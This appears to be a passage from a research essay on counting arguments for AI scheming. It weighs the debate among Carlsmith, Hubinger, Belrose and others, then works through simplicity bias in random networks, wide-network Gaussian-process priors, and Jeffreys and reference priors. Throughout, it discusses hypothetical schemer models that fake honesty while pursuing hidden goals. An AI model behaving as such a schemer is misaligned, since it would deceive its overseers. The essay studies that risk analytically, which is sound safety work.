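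Carlsmith grants that schemers probably can have simpler goals than other models, other things equal, but estimates that this saves only a small share of a model's parameters. Suppose a trillion-parameter model uses at most 1% of its capacity to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes at most about a million parameters, or a millionth of the model. This overstates the saving, because a schemer also needs the concept of honesty to fake it. The schemer saves only the parameters needed to turn that concept into a goal. If the world model contains 2^50 concepts, pointing to one of them takes at most 50 bits on average. At one parameter per bit, that is one twenty-billionth of the model.

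How much 50 bits matters depends on how training responds to simplicity. If simpler goals help only by freeing parameters for other uses, as in the story Carlsmith finds most compelling, then 50 parameters in a trillion should hardly matter. If training picks models with probability proportional to 2^(−length), as under the universal prior, then 50 bits means odds of about a million billion to one. Carlsmith doesn't take this assumption for granted, but Hubinger's talk of being underwater depends on something like it. This seems to be the crux of their disagreement, and they can't settle it by defining simplicity.

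Carlsmith also points out that if training selects very strongly for simple goals, and "maximize hydrogen" happens to be the simplest long-term goal, we should expect models whose goal is to maximize hydrogen, even if their training was all about gold coins. Few people who worry about scheming expect this. A preference for simple patterns helps a model predict the world to the extent that the world has simple patterns, but there is no corresponding fact about which goal is true.

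### The argument over formalisms

Belrose's main objection was that the universal prior and similar priors that favour fast programs or small circuits don't apply to neural networks. Deep learning searches through the parameters of a circuit whose structure, size and running time are fixed in advance, rather than through programs of different lengths.

Hubinger agreed that Kolmogorov complexity is "egregiously wrong" about some aspects of networks but said that the criticism of the essay didn't depend on it. In Hubinger's view, others could substitute any formalism they thought more accurate, but they needed one because informal reasoning about measures easily goes wrong. Hubinger compared a formalism to a proof-checker, which can catch an invalid step but not a false assumption. Belrose answered that an obviously incorrect formalism is much worse than none. Turner thought the symbols gave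 the worry "unearned credibility", since they only restated intuitions about goals and world models.

Hubinger was right on one narrow point. Belrose asked for a version of the universal prior in which all programs have the same length, and such versions exist. Suppose every program of exactly T bits is equally likely. If a function needs only C bits, the other T − C are free, so at least 2^(T−C) of the 2^T programs compute it, a share of at least 2^(−C). The five-bit machine above works this way. One can also cap the running time. So a fixed size doesn't rule out a bias towards functions that need few bits, though this argument doesn't settle whether a network's weights behave like the bits of such a program.

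The critics had the stronger case about what Hubinger had shown. Turner pointed out that Hubinger never mentions Turing machines or bitstrings in the talk, and that "only one" Christ makes no sense as a count of parameter settings, because symmetries give every such model infinitely many. Quintin Pope added that the number of Pascals would be irrelevant unless Hubinger was assuming a roughly uniform prior over ways of specifying goals. Hubinger replied that it was a high-level talk and that the intended argument had always been about parameterizations. The transcript is consistent with both readings, since Hubinger, when asked what "model space" meant, said it was usually either the space of weights or the space of functions.

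When Turner asked for a link to a valid count over parameters, nobody produced one. Hubinger conceded that people had written up little good formal analysis, and that we don't understand parameter space well enough to count over it effectively. Both sides accepted the initialization distribution as the measure over parameter settings, but Hubinger warned that it is hard to get from such low-level descriptions to a property like deception. Someone in the thread wrote that saying more parameter settings correspond to schemers than to aligned models is a substantive empirical claim that could easily turn out to be false.

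Ryan Greenblatt, also an AI safety researcher, sketched a possible better argument. To perform well, a network probably has to predict many long-range outcomes, but it needs only one computation that tracks its reward almost perfectly. If training picked a goal at random from among the network's internal predictions, the goal would more likely concern some long-range outcome than reward. This argument at least refers to quantities one could look for in a real network. But it assumes that the network has a separate slot for its goal, which Greenblatt acknowledged one could dispute, and it includes no numbers.

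### Do short programs take up more parameter space?

Sterkenburg (2026) notes that researchers regularly use Solomonoff induction, which is Bayesian prediction with the universal prior, to help explain modern deep learning. In *Proof idea*, Bushnaq (2025) aimed to make this connection exact by showing that a uniform prior over a transformer's weights acts like a uniform prior over programs with limited length, memory and running time. Some weights would simulate a universal machine, and others would store the program it runs. A shorter program would leave more of the storage weights free to vary, so it would occupy more volume in weight space.

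Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, proved part of this. The first result concerns programs. Give every program of T bits equal prior probability, stop each one after a set time, and update on N labelled examples. The total expected error, in bits, is then at most the error of any efficient program in the set plus the length of that program's shortest version. The second result replaces programs with D real-valued parameters, uniform over a box. For any parameter setting w* and any tolerance ε,

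total error ≤ C(w*, ε) + Nε + the error of w*,

where C(w*, ε) is −log₂ of the share of the box in which the predictions stay within ε of those of w* (measured in log-probability) on every possible input. Neither result needs the inputs to come from a fixed distribution, so both still hold when deployment differs from training. That makes them more relevant to scheming than most such bounds.

But C(w*, ε) measures volume, not program length. It counts a function as "simple" if the function's parameter settings fill much of the box, which is close to what Carlsmith calls trivial simplicity. The proof works for any parameterized family of functions, including polynomials, and Bushnaq doubts that a uniform prior over polynomials behaves much like a uniform prior over programs.

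To infer that schemers occupy more of parameter space than aligned models because their programs are shorter, one would need a lower bound on the volume of functions with short programs and an upper bound on the volume of functions without them. The upper bound seems attainable, because a universal machine can simulate a network, so a function that fills much of parameter space can't need a very long program. Bushnaq guesses that a conjecture along these lines is true. Carlsmith discusses a related result, the Levin bound, by which the probability of drawing a function f at random is at most 2^(−K(f) + O(1)). Carlsmith suspects that this bound is nearly vacuous, since it seems to hold for any distribution over parameters and so reveals little about a particular one.

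The lower bound is harder to prove. Bushnaq thinks it is probably false for networks in general, and tried and failed to prove it for transformers that feed their output back in as input. The difficulty comes from the weights that a short program leaves unused. A very negative bias switches off a spare neuron, and its other weights can then vary a good deal, but not without limit, because large enough values would switch it back on. In the comments under *From SLT to AIT*, Bushnaq explained that, because of this limit, each extra bit of program length shrinks the parameter volume by more than half.

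An earlier calculation under *Proof idea* shows how large the loss can be. With f bits per parameter and a network d neurons wide, each bit of program length added f × (4.5 + 2.5d) bits to the bound. For 16-bit parameters and a width of 1,000, that is about 40,000 bits. Bushnaq called the construction "stupidly inefficient" and hoped to improve it. Even a better construction wouldn't show that networks find functions by simulating programs. When a researcher in singular learning theory pressed the point, Bushnaq agreed that program length gives only an upper bound on a solution's complexity in the network, which might have a simpler way to make the same predictions. For networks that don't feed their output back in, Bushnaq expected the relevant quantity to be closer to circuit size than to program length.

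So these results only partly answer Belrose's objection. They show that the same mathematics applies to learning over programs and learning over weights, but not that the two priors rank functions in the same order. They also concern exact Bayesian updating, which Bushnaq thinks SGD only roughly approximates.

Musat (2026) proved bounds in both directions for a different prior. The theorem covers looped networks, which apply the same layers repeatedly, with weights stored at a fixed precision. The smallest total weight such a network needs to output a given bit string equals the string's Kolmogorov complexity, up to a logarithmic factor. Weight decay, a common technique that keeps shrinking the weights during training, therefore corresponds to something close to the universal prior. This is the best support so far for reasoning about networks in terms of program length, but the theorem describes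 the smallest possible weights, which training may not find.

The logarithmic factor also limits what we can conclude about goals from the theorem. For a string with a complexity of 10,000 bits, the factor is around 13, so if one string is twice as complex as another, the theorem can't determine which needs smaller weights. Carlsmith thinks two goals might differ by about 50 bits, but a capable model's world model may take billions of bits to describe. A 50-bit difference in that total would be far too small for the theorem to determine which goal needs smaller weights.

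## The view that the initialization distribution is the right prior

Training code commonly draws the initial weights from a Gaussian with mean zero and a variance that shrinks as the layers get wider. The induced prior over functions is a physical prior, in the sense that it describes how often a real process produces each function, so it needs no principle of indifference. The engineer may have picked the Gaussian arbitrarily, but the choice determines real frequencies, as the weighting of a loaded die does.

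Using the initialization distribution also avoids a problem with plain volume in parameter space, which is often infinite. Scherlis and Belrose (2025) encountered this problem in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, with a network that classifies images of digits. Several pixels were never used in the validation images, so the weights attached to them could take any value without affecting the network's behaviour on those images. This made the region of equivalent networks unbounded. Under the initialization distribution, the same region has a finite probability because very large weights are very improbable.

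### Where Belrose and Hubinger agree

Both sides in the comments under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* accepted the initialization distribution as the measure over parameter settings. Belrose said that an argument using this distribution instead of ordinary volume doesn't appeal to indifference and so isn't a counting argument, but allowed that the difference might be terminological.

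The difference is mostly terminological, except that an argument from initialization requires facts about how engineers build networks, and its conclusion can differ from one network to the next. People can apply an argument from indifference to any future system without knowing how it will be built.

Belrose also pointed to a version of this prior that researchers can already calculate, the neural network Gaussian process, which describes very wide networks at initialization. Hubinger called this "exactly the sort of counting argument that I like", but again warned that it is hard to connect to deception. Belrose, who had never seen such an argument, challenged Hubinger to make one, and nobody in the thread did.

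### Computing the prior for a wide network

Sampling the prior directly works for a small network but quickly becomes infeasible as networks grow. Scherlis and Belrose estimated a chance of about 1 in 10^360,000,000 that random initialization would produce the trained language model Pythia 31M, which is tiny by current standards, or a network that closely matches its behaviour.

Very wide networks allow an exact calculation instead. Radford Neal showed this in the 1990s for networks with one hidden layer, and *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (Lee, Bahri and colleagues, 2017) extended it to deeper ones. Each output is a sum of contributions, one from each neuron in the last hidden layer. At initialization these contributions are independent and have the same distribution, so by the central limit theorem their sum approaches a Gaussian as the number of neurons grows. In this limit,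 the outputs on any finite set of inputs are also jointly Gaussian, which by definition makes the function a draw from a Gaussian process.

Since the mean is zero, all we need is the kernel K(x, x′), the covariance between the outputs on two inputs x and x′. Let the biases have variance σ_b², and let the weights have variance σ_w² divided by the number of connections entering a neuron. For inputs made up of d numbers, the signals entering the hidden layer have the kernel

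K⁰(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² (x·x′)/d

and the outputs of a network with one hidden layer have the kernel

K¹(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² E[φ(u)φ(v)].

Here φ is the function each neuron applies to its input, and u and v are Gaussian variables whose variances and covariance come from K⁰. Each further layer repeats the second step. Lee and colleagues let the layers become infinitely wide one after another, while *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (2018) covers the case where all the layers widen at once.

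For ReLU neurons the expectation has an exact formula. With no biases and σ_w² = 2, a standard choice, each hidden layer turns a correlation of r between two inputs into

[√(1 − r²) + (π − arccos r)·r] / π.

The correlation between two inputs at right angles rises from 0 to 0.32 after one hidden layer, 0.49 after two and 0.87 after ten, so a deep random network gives similar outputs even for unrelated inputs.

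This is enough to work out the prior over the 16 functions from two bits to one bit, the same functions that the five-bit machines computed. We write the input bits as −1 and +1, and read a positive output as 1 and a negative output as 0. The last column again conditions the prior on training data in which the inputs 00 and 01 both have output 0.

| Prior | "Always 0" | "Copy the first bit" | "1 only if both bits are 1" | "1 if the bits differ" | Output 0 for input 10, after training |
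|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over functions | 6.3% | 6.3% | 6.3% | 6.3% | 50% |
| Wide network, one hidden layer | 12.0% | 6.8% | 5.7% | 1.7% | 59% |
| Wide network, ten hidden layers | 34.9% | 1.7% | 2.6% | 1.2% | 90% |

Both networks favour constant functions, the deeper one much more strongly. The middle of the ranking depends on depth, since copying the first bit is more probable than "1 only if both bits are 1" with one hidden layer and less probable with ten. Anyone can tell which ranking applies by counting the network's layers, whereas no similar check settles the difference between the two machines' rankings.

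The central limit theorem also removes much of the prior's dependence on the choice of coordinates. In the earlier example of a line with slope c = ab, which has a single hidden unit, weights uniform on [−1, 1] give a nearly flat line a probability of 5.6%. Weights that are cubes of uniform numbers, rescaled to have the same variance, give it 46%. With a very large number of hidden units, the slope is a sum of many such products divided by the square root of their number. Both choices then give 2.4%, because only the variance of the weights still matters. This helps explain why Valle Pérez and colleagues saw so little change when they swapped Gaussian weights for uniform ones. The choice of variance can still matter a great deal, though.

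In *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026) address the complaint that priors over weights are meaningless. They condition a Gaussian prior for a similar linear network with M hidden units on the slope being exactly β. Although the data then fix the function completely, any single weight is distributed almost as it was under the prior, with nearly the same variance. The two weights of a unit have a covariance of only β/M, which is 0.001 for a slope of 1 and 1,000 units. A prior over weights therefore has predictable consequences for the weights of a large network, but this does not establish whether it is a sensible prior over functions.

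### How strongly random networks favour simple functions

The best-known evidence comes from Valle Pérez and colleagues, who sampled a seven-input network up to ten billion times. The observed frequencies closely follow Zipf's law, under which the r-th most common of the 2^128 functions has a probability of 1/(r ln 2^128), or about 1/(89r). If the law holds for all the functions, their probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude.

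The law fits impressively well with no adjustable parameters, but most of those 39 orders of magnitude are extrapolation, because the sample could not detect functions rarer than one in ten billion. By the same law, functions more probable than that account for only about a fifth of the total probability, so most random networks of this kind compute a function that one wouldn't expect to see even once in a sample of that size.

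The explanation that Valle Pérez and colleagues offer rests on a general bound for maps from inputs to outputs:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−a·K̃(f) + b)

Here K̃(f) is a computable stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, and a and b depend on the map but not on f. To measure K̃, the researchers wrote a function's 128 outputs as a string and ran the standard Lempel–Ziv compression algorithm over it in both directions. K̃ is higher when the algorithm splits the string into more chunks. A constant function scores 7, the lowest possible value. The common functions in the experiment had low K̃.

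The bound applies only if the map itself has a short description, is nonlinear, has many more inputs than outputs and doesn't mainly produce random-looking results. Networks plausibly meet these conditions, though the last is perhaps the least understood. Even then, the bound implies only that any outputs the map favours must be simple. It doesn't prove that the map favours any, and a simple function can still be very rare. Randomly drawn outputs tend to lie close to the bound, but this isn't guaranteed for any particular function. That is a serious gap, because arguments about goals usually concern particular functions. The score also depends on the order in which one lists the inputs, which has nothing to do with the function.

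Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, looked at the total probability of all functions with the same complexity. The number of functions with complexity K grows as about 2^K, while each one's probability falls as about 2^(−K). The two effects cancel, so a random network's function is about equally likely to have any level of complexity, even though each simple function is far more probable than each complex one.

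This balance matters for counting arguments because a small change in the exponent would upset it. Suppose probability fell as 2^(−0.9K) instead. A function of complexity 100 would then be 2^72 times less probable than one of complexity 20, but there would be 2^80 times as many functions that complex, so as a group they would be 256 times more probable. With 1.1 in place of 0.9, they would be 256 times less probable. So to tell whether a large class of complicated functions outweighs a small class of simple ones, we need to know the exponent precisely, as well as which class is larger and which is simpler.

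Mingard and colleagues suggest exploring links between these results and the universal prior. Sterkenburg is sceptical in *Solomonoff induction* (2026). Any probability distribution corresponds to some code that gives probable things short descriptions, so every learning method prefers what is "simple" in some code. Sterkenburg finds it interesting that a network's prior resembles the one implied by a popular compression algorithm, but doubts that treating the network's prior as a proxy for "the" universal prior is useful or even meaningful. Sterkenburg thinks it more helpful to ask which kinds of data this particular bias suits.

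### How the bias depends on the design

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) argue that neural networks have no inherent bias towards simplicity. They gave networks of many architectures random weights and recorded their outputs over a regular grid of inputs. They then measured the complexity of the outputs by the share of high-frequency waves in them, the order of the polynomials needed to reproduce them, and how well they compressed.

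Almost all the random ReLU networks computed simple functions, whatever their depth and however large their weights. With other activation functions, such as tanh (a smooth S-shaped curve) or a sine wave, complexity rose steeply as the weights grew or the researchers added layers. Width made no difference. Layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network, removed the effect of weight size. Residual connections, which let signals skip past a layer, lowered complexity, and multiplying signals together raised it. Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, inherit these tendencies and produce simple sequences when their weights are random. Drawing the weights from Gaussian or long-tailed distributions instead of a uniform one gave similar results.

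Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference among frequencies. With random weights, it computes functions that look like white noise. Gradient descent can train it, but it is useless in practice. This suggests a selection effect. The prior is a fact about a process, but people chose that process partly for its results. Engineers kept the designs that generalized well, and those designs have a prior that suits the data people care about.

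The prior can change substantially with σ_w, the scale of the initial weights. Mingard and colleagues varied σ_w in randomly sampled ten-layer tanh networks on the same seven-input task. At σ_w = 1 they found the balance described above. At σ_w = 8 the random networks mostly computed complex functions. The simplest functions were still about 10^25 times more probable than the average function, but this wasn't enough to offset the growth in the number of functions with complexity. After training on half of the 128 inputs, the σ_w = 8 networks made many more mistakes on the other half than the σ_w = 1 networks did, at least when the target function was simple. On very complex targets both did badly.

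Recent papers mostly assume the simplicity bias and work out its consequences. According to *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026), random guessing finds a network that fits the data in only a few attempts if the target is simple. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes a 2025 project that designed activation functions to favour complexity instead. It also cites work showing that transformers' simplicity bias is so extreme that they fail to learn from some specially constructed noisy datasets, although the same bias helps elsewhere.

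### Simple functions and simple goals

The architecture, depth and scale of the weights together determine a definite prior over functions. Getting odds for scheming from that prior also requires knowing which functions schemers implement and the total probability of those functions. The experiments measured complexity on 128-bit strings or small grids of outputs. Nobody has measured how the complexity of a capable model's behaviour depends on its goal.

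A short description in English or code doesn't reliably indicate that a function is probable at initialization. Parity, the task of checking whether an odd number of a chosen set of input bits are 1, takes one line of code. It is nevertheless a standard hard case for neural networks because, as *Sometimes less is more* explains, it doesn't break down into simpler correlations that a network could learn first. The two-bit version, "1 if the bits differ", and its opposite are the least probable functions in the wide networks above, at either depth. Similarly, the short description of a goal like "maximize hydrogen" doesn't imply that networks pursuing it fill much of the initialization distribution.

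The Gaussian-process limit is especially awkward for reasoning about goals. Lee and colleagues point out that in an infinitely wide network any two outputs are independent, even though both use the same hidden neurons. Conditioning the prior on data about one output therefore changes nothing about the other. A model with a goal would presumably coordinate many outputs to pursue it, but this prior contains no such coordination. Real training can change the hidden layers so that what a network learns for one output affects the others. Mingard and colleagues think this sort of learning probably plays an important part in the success of networks on large datasets.

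Measuring volumes directly, rather than using the limit, requires very high precision. The estimate for Pythia 31M is about 1.2 billion bits, while Carlsmith guessed that the goals of a schemer and a non-schemer might differ by 50 bits, which is 15 orders of magnitude. The simplest estimator that Scherlis and Belrose considered is typically millions of orders of magnitude too low. Their improved version reduces this error, but it would have to be accurate to about one part in 24 million to detect a 50-bit difference, even in this very small model.

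This view also assumes that training picks functions roughly in proportion to their prior probability and starts from random rather than pretrained weights. Mingard and colleagues expect the prior to explain why large networks generalize at all, but suspect that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from further biases that the optimizer introduces.

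## The view that a prior should not depend on the choice of coordinates

Statisticians faced the problem of arbitrary coordinates long before large neural networks existed. A scientist who reports an analysis needs a prior that other scientists can accept, and they have little reason to accept one that would have been different if the scientist had worked with the logarithm of a quantity instead of the quantity itself. In 1946 Harold Jeffreys proposed a rule for choosing priors that gives the same answers either way, and it became the starting point for objective Bayesian statistics. As Bernardo (2005) explains in *Reference Analysis*, "objective" here has the narrow meaning that the conclusions depend only on the assumed model and the observed data.

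### Fisher information and the Jeffreys prior

Suppose a coin lands heads with an unknown probability w. Some changes in w are much easier to detect than others. Telling a coin with w = 0.01 from one with w = 0.02 takes less than a fifteenth as many tosses as telling 0.50 from 0.51. Fisher information measures this sensitivity. For a model with one parameter θ it is

I(θ) = E[(∂ ln p(x|θ)/∂θ)²]

where p(x|θ) is the probability of the data x, and E averages over data drawn from the model at that value of θ. For a single toss, the derivative is 1/w after heads and −1/(1 − w) after tails, so

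I(w) = w · 1/w² + (1 − w) · 1/(1 − w)² = 1/(w(1 − w)).

This equals 4 for a fair coin and about 101 at w = 0.01. A model with several parameters has a matrix of such numbers. The entry in row i and column j is the average product of the derivatives with respect to parameters i and j.

Fisher information also provides a measure of distance. If θ changes by a small amount dθ, the KL divergence between the old and new predictions is about ½ I(θ) dθ², so √I(θ) · dθ behaves like a length. *Information geometry of multiparameter models* (Quinn, Abbott and colleagues, 2021) describes it as distance in units of standard deviations. Two parameter settings are far apart if the data they generate are easy to distinguish, regardless of the choice of coordinates.

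The Jeffreys prior spreads probability evenly over this distance, so its density is proportional to √I(θ). To check that the choice of coordinates drops out, let φ be any other smooth coordinate for the same models. By the chain rule,

∂ ln p/∂φ = (∂ ln p/∂θ) · (dθ/dφ).

Squaring and averaging gives I(φ) = I(θ) · (dθ/dφ)², and taking the square root gives

√I(φ) = √I(θ) · |dθ/dφ|.

This is the change-of-variables rule for densities, so Jeffreys's rule gives any set of models the same probability whether it is applied to θ or to φ. With several parameters, the determinant of the Fisher information is multiplied by the square of the Jacobian determinant. Its square root is then multiplied by the absolute value of the Jacobian determinant, as the change-of-variables rule requires.

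For the coin, √I(w) integrates to π, so the Jeffreys density is 1/(π√(w(1 − w))). Under this prior, the probability that w is below b is (2/π) arcsin √b, which is about 20% for b = 0.1. A uniform prior on w gives 10%.

We can also describe the coin by its log-odds, φ = ln(w/(1 − w)). The Fisher information becomes w(1 − w), and the Jeffreys density becomes 1/(2π cosh(φ/2)), a bell-shaped curve centred on zero. A bias of 0.1 corresponds to log-odds of −2.2, and the area under this curve to the left of −2.2 is again about 20%. A prior that is uniform in log-odds between −10 and 10 would put 39% of its probability there.

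Jeffreys's rule is still a form of indifference, since a one-parameter Jeffreys prior is always uniform in some coordinate. For the coin, that coordinate is arcsin √w. But the experiment determines the coordinate, so the statistician doesn't have to choose it. Jeffreys's rule needs only a model of how the data arise, whereas Jaynes needed a symmetry in the problem to single out one prior.

The rule also gives a definite answer for a line through the origin with slope c between −1 and 1. Suppose the experiment measures the line's height at x = 1, with Gaussian noise of a fixed size. Every slope is then equally easy to distinguish from nearby slopes, so the Jeffreys prior is uniform on the slope, and a nearly flat line has probability 1%. If the lines are described by the cube root of the slope instead, the rule gives a different density but the same 1% probability.

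### A convention rather than a discovery

*The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules* (Kass and Wasserman, 1996) traces how Jeffreys's view of such priors changed. In 1931 Jeffreys held that a proposition has exactly one probability given a body of data, and that anyone who assigns another is wrong. Later, Jeffreys compared choosing a prior to choosing units of measurement, which scientists can settle by international agreement. When the statistician Leonard Savage objected that nobody had defined "know nothing", Jeffreys questioned whether anyone needed a definition.

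By the 1990s, according to Kass and Wasserman, statisticians rarely claimed that any prior was truly uninformative, and instead compared priors by how well they worked. One test is whether a one-sided interval with 95% posterior probability contains the true value in about 95% of repeated experiments. In regular one-parameter problems with n observations, the gap between the two percentages generally shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but with the Jeffreys prior it shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/n.

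### The prior from which data teach the most

In 1979, José Bernardo derived the Jeffreys prior in a different way, by looking for the prior under which the data would be most informative about the parameters. The KL divergence from the prior to the posterior measures how much the data change the distribution over parameters. Because the data aren't known in advance, Bernardo averages this divergence over the data distribution implied by the model and prior. The average is the mutual information between parameters and data. It is small when the prior is sharply peaked, because the data then add little information. The reference prior maximizes this mutual information in the limit of unlimited data.

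Since KL divergence doesn't depend on coordinates, neither does mutual information, so the reference prior is coordinate-free by construction. A short calculation shows why it usually coincides with the Jeffreys prior when there is one parameter. Mutual information equals the entropy of the prior (the average of −ln q) minus the average entropy of the posterior. With n observations and n large, the posterior is normally close to a Gaussian with variance 1/(n·I(θ)), and a Gaussian with variance v has entropy ½ ln(2πe·v). So the mutual information is approximately

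−∫ q ln q dθ − ∫ q · ½ ln(2πe/(n·I(θ))) dθ = ½ ln(n/2πe) + ∫ q ln(√I(θ)/q) dθ.

Let c be the total area under √I(θ), so that the Jeffreys density is J = √I(θ)/c. The right-hand side then becomes

½ ln(n/2πe) + ln c − KL(q‖J).

Only the last term depends on the prior, and it is zero only when q = J. For the coin, a uniform prior on w falls 0.21 bits short of the maximum in a long run of tosses.

The argument assumes that the posterior becomes Gaussian, which it sometimes doesn't. If measurements are spread evenly between 0 and an unknown θ, the posterior has a sharp edge at the largest measurement, however many measurements there are. Jeffreys's formula doesn't apply in this case, but a reference prior still exists and is proportional to 1/θ. *The Formal Definition of Reference Priors* (Berger, Bernardo and Sun, 2009) replaced Bernardo's partly informal definition with a rigorous one that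 covers such cases. It also gave a way to approximate the prior numerically when no formula is available.

### Why several parameters need an order

Suppose a laboratory measures each of n objects twice, using an instrument whose error variance σ² is unknown. The n + 1 parameters are the sizes of the objects and σ. Applying Jeffreys's rule to all of them jointly gives a prior proportional to 1/σ^(n+1). As n grows, the posterior mean of the variance converges to half the true value, because each object adds data about σ but also adds a parameter, which makes the joint prior favor small errors more strongly.

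James Berger and Bernardo avoid this by asking the user which parameter matters most. If it is σ, they first hold σ fixed and find the reference prior for the objects' sizes. They then use that prior to average over the sizes, which leaves a model whose only parameter is σ, and find the reference prior for that model. The combined prior is proportional to 1/σ, and the estimate of the variance now converges to the true value.

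With more parameters, the user has to rank them all, and different rankings usually give different priors. Mendoza and Gutiérrez-Peña (2015), in *Comment on Article by Berger, Bernardo, and Sun*, note that Bernardo's original method treated parameters jointly, but it produced the multivariate Jeffreys prior, which leads to paradoxes in some cases. The reference prior can also change with the quantity of interest. The mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution share a reference prior, but their ratio has a different one. Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2015), in *Rejoinder to Article by Berger, Bernardo, and Sun*, concede that a prior that is optimal for everything is probably unattainable, and that one may have to settle for a prior that is reasonable for everything of interest.

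The prior this method gives no longer depends on the coordinates, but it does depend on the question. Someone using the method to assess a network's goals could get one prior when asking whether the network is honest and another when asking whether it seeks power.

### Priors for a fixed amount of data

Bernardo takes the limit of unlimited data because, for any fixed amount, the prior that maximizes mutual information almost always puts all its mass on isolated points. *Maximizing the information learned from finite data selects a simple model* (Mattingly, Transtrum and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a coin tossed once. The best prior puts half its mass on w = 0 and half on w = 1. The toss then reveals the value of w and so provides one bit of information, the most a single toss can give.

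For two tosses, the best prior puts 15/34 of its mass, about 44%, on a coin that always lands heads, the same on a coin that always lands tails, and the remaining 12% on a fair coin. As the number of tosses grows, the best prior spreads its mass over more points and approaches the Jeffreys prior.

To see why the points are isolated, let D(w) be the KL divergence from the distribution of data at w to the overall distribution that the prior predicts. The mutual information is the average of D(w) over the prior. If D were higher at one value of w than at another that carries mass, moving a little mass from the second to the first would increase the average. So at the optimum, D has the same value wherever there is mass and is no higher elsewhere. If the mass filled an interval, D would be constant on that interval. Because D is analytic, it would then be constant everywhere, which happens only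 when the model has a continuous symmetry. For one toss, D(w) is one bit minus the entropy of the toss, and is largest only at w = 0 and w = 1.

Limited data can also distinguish only a limited number of models. Gao, Ramesh and Chaudhari (2022), in *Deep Reference Priors*, cite a theorem that, under mild conditions, the best prior puts all its probability on no more points than there are possible data sets. For n coin tosses, where only the number of heads matters, that means at most n + 1 points.

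| Prior on the coin | Probability that w is below 0.1 | Expected information from one toss | Shortfall from the maximum after very many tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on w | 10% | 0.28 bits | 0.21 bits |
| Jeffreys | 20% | 0.44 bits | 0 |
| Uniform on log-odds from −10 to 10 | 39% | 0.76 bits | 1.05 bits |
| Half on w = 0, half on w = 1 | 50% | 1 bit | grows without limit |

Mattingly and colleagues think statisticians should take the isolated points seriously, because real experiments have limited data and the points tend to pick out simpler models. But such a prior leads to strange beliefs. Someone who held the two-point prior and saw one toss land heads would be certain that the coin can never land tails.

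### What these priors are for

Bernardo offers reference priors as a way to report results to people who disagree, not as beliefs, and compares them to a jury, an analogy borrowed from the statisticians George Box and George Tiao. A court picks jurors with no connection to the case so that the testimony will outweigh what they thought beforehand, and a scientist picks a reference prior so that the data will outweigh anyone's prior opinion. Readers can then compare the result with the one they get from their own priors and see how much their opinions contribute. Bernardo even says that reference priors should not be interpreted as probability distributions. They are devices for calculating a posterior, and only the posterior has a meaning as probability.

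This purpose helps answer the complaint that such priors depend on the experiment. Suppose a coin lands heads for the first time on the tenth toss. The same tosses give different posteriors depending on when the experimenter planned to stop. If the plan was to toss the coin ten times, the prior is the usual Jeffreys one, and the posterior mean of w, the probability of heads, is 13.6%. If the plan was to stop at the first head, the expected number of tosses is 1/w, so the Fisher information is 1/w times that of a single toss. The prior is then proportional to 1/(w√(1 − w)), and the posterior mean is 9.5%.

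Many Bayesians object that intentions about when to stop give no information about the coin. Bernardo agrees that a person's real beliefs about w shouldn't depend on the design. But a reference prior is for answering a conditional question, what one could conclude if prior information were minimal compared with what this experiment could reveal, and the answer can reasonably vary with the experiment. That seems a fair defence of a reporting standard, but it doesn't help someone who wants a single prior probability that w is below 0.1.

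### Infinite priors and many parameters

Many reference priors, such as 1/σ, are improper, which means their total mass is infinite. Bayes' theorem often still gives a sensible posterior, but not always. In an example that Berger and colleagues take from earlier work, θ is an unknown positive whole number, and the observation x is equally likely to be 2θ, 2θ + 1, or half of θ rounded down. If x = 10, then θ must be 5, 20 or 21. A uniform prior over the positive whole numbers makes these equally likely, so it gives "20 or 21" a probability of 2/3. But θ is one of the two larger candidates only when x came from halving, which happens a third of the time whatever θ is, so anyone who bets at the posterior's odds will lose steadily.

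Berger and colleagues respond by restricting which improper priors are allowed. They limit the parameter to a finite range, where the prior is proper, and then let the range grow. The resulting posteriors must approach the improper prior's posterior both for each data set and on average over the data. In the example, the uniform prior fails this test, while the prior 1/θ passes it and gives "20 or 21" a probability of about 1/3.

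Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2015), in *Overall Objective Priors*, consider a very spread-out proper prior more dangerous than an improper one, although it seems easier to use. When an improper prior produces a meaningless posterior, the computation usually fails visibly, whereas a spread-out prior produces an answer that depends on exactly how spread out it is. Baillie, Van Biesbroeck and Gauchy (2025), in *Variational inference for approximate reference priors using neural networks*, use a more recent method that maximizes a version of mutual information subject to a constraint that forces the prior to be proper. This works, but the result is the Jeffreys prior multiplied by a factor that depends on the constraint, which somebody has to choose.

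The objection about many parameters is harder to answer. Berger and colleagues know of no model with several parameters for which they would recommend the plain Jeffreys prior. Kass and Wasserman conclude that Jeffreys's rule and its variants are reasonable when data are plentiful, but warn that when samples are small relative to the number of parameters, "it is dangerous to put faith in any 'default' solution". This is a problem for using these priors to predict goals, because they are safest when the data would overwhelm any reasonable prior. A schemer and an honest model can fit the training data equally well, and then the prior alone determines which is more probable.

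### Invariance and physical processes

Even where a coordinate-free prior works as intended, it doesn't describe how the thing in question came about. The Jeffreys prior gives a 20% probability that a coin lands heads less than a tenth of the time, but nobody should expect a fifth of the coins from a mint to behave like that. The actual share depends on the mint's machinery, which isn't in Jeffreys's formula.

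Reference priors for a finite list of possibilities illustrate the same point about trained networks. Bernardo proves that the reference prior is uniform if the data can eventually tell all the possibilities on the list apart. The possible mappings from pairs of 4-digit numbers to sums form such a list, provided every addition problem has some chance of appearing in the data. Their reference prior is therefore uniform over functions, which means that 992 correct sums give no information about the next one. This prior has a clear rationale as a neutral standard, since under it we learn as much as possible from each new sum, but it is badly wrong as a forecast of what gradient descent will find.

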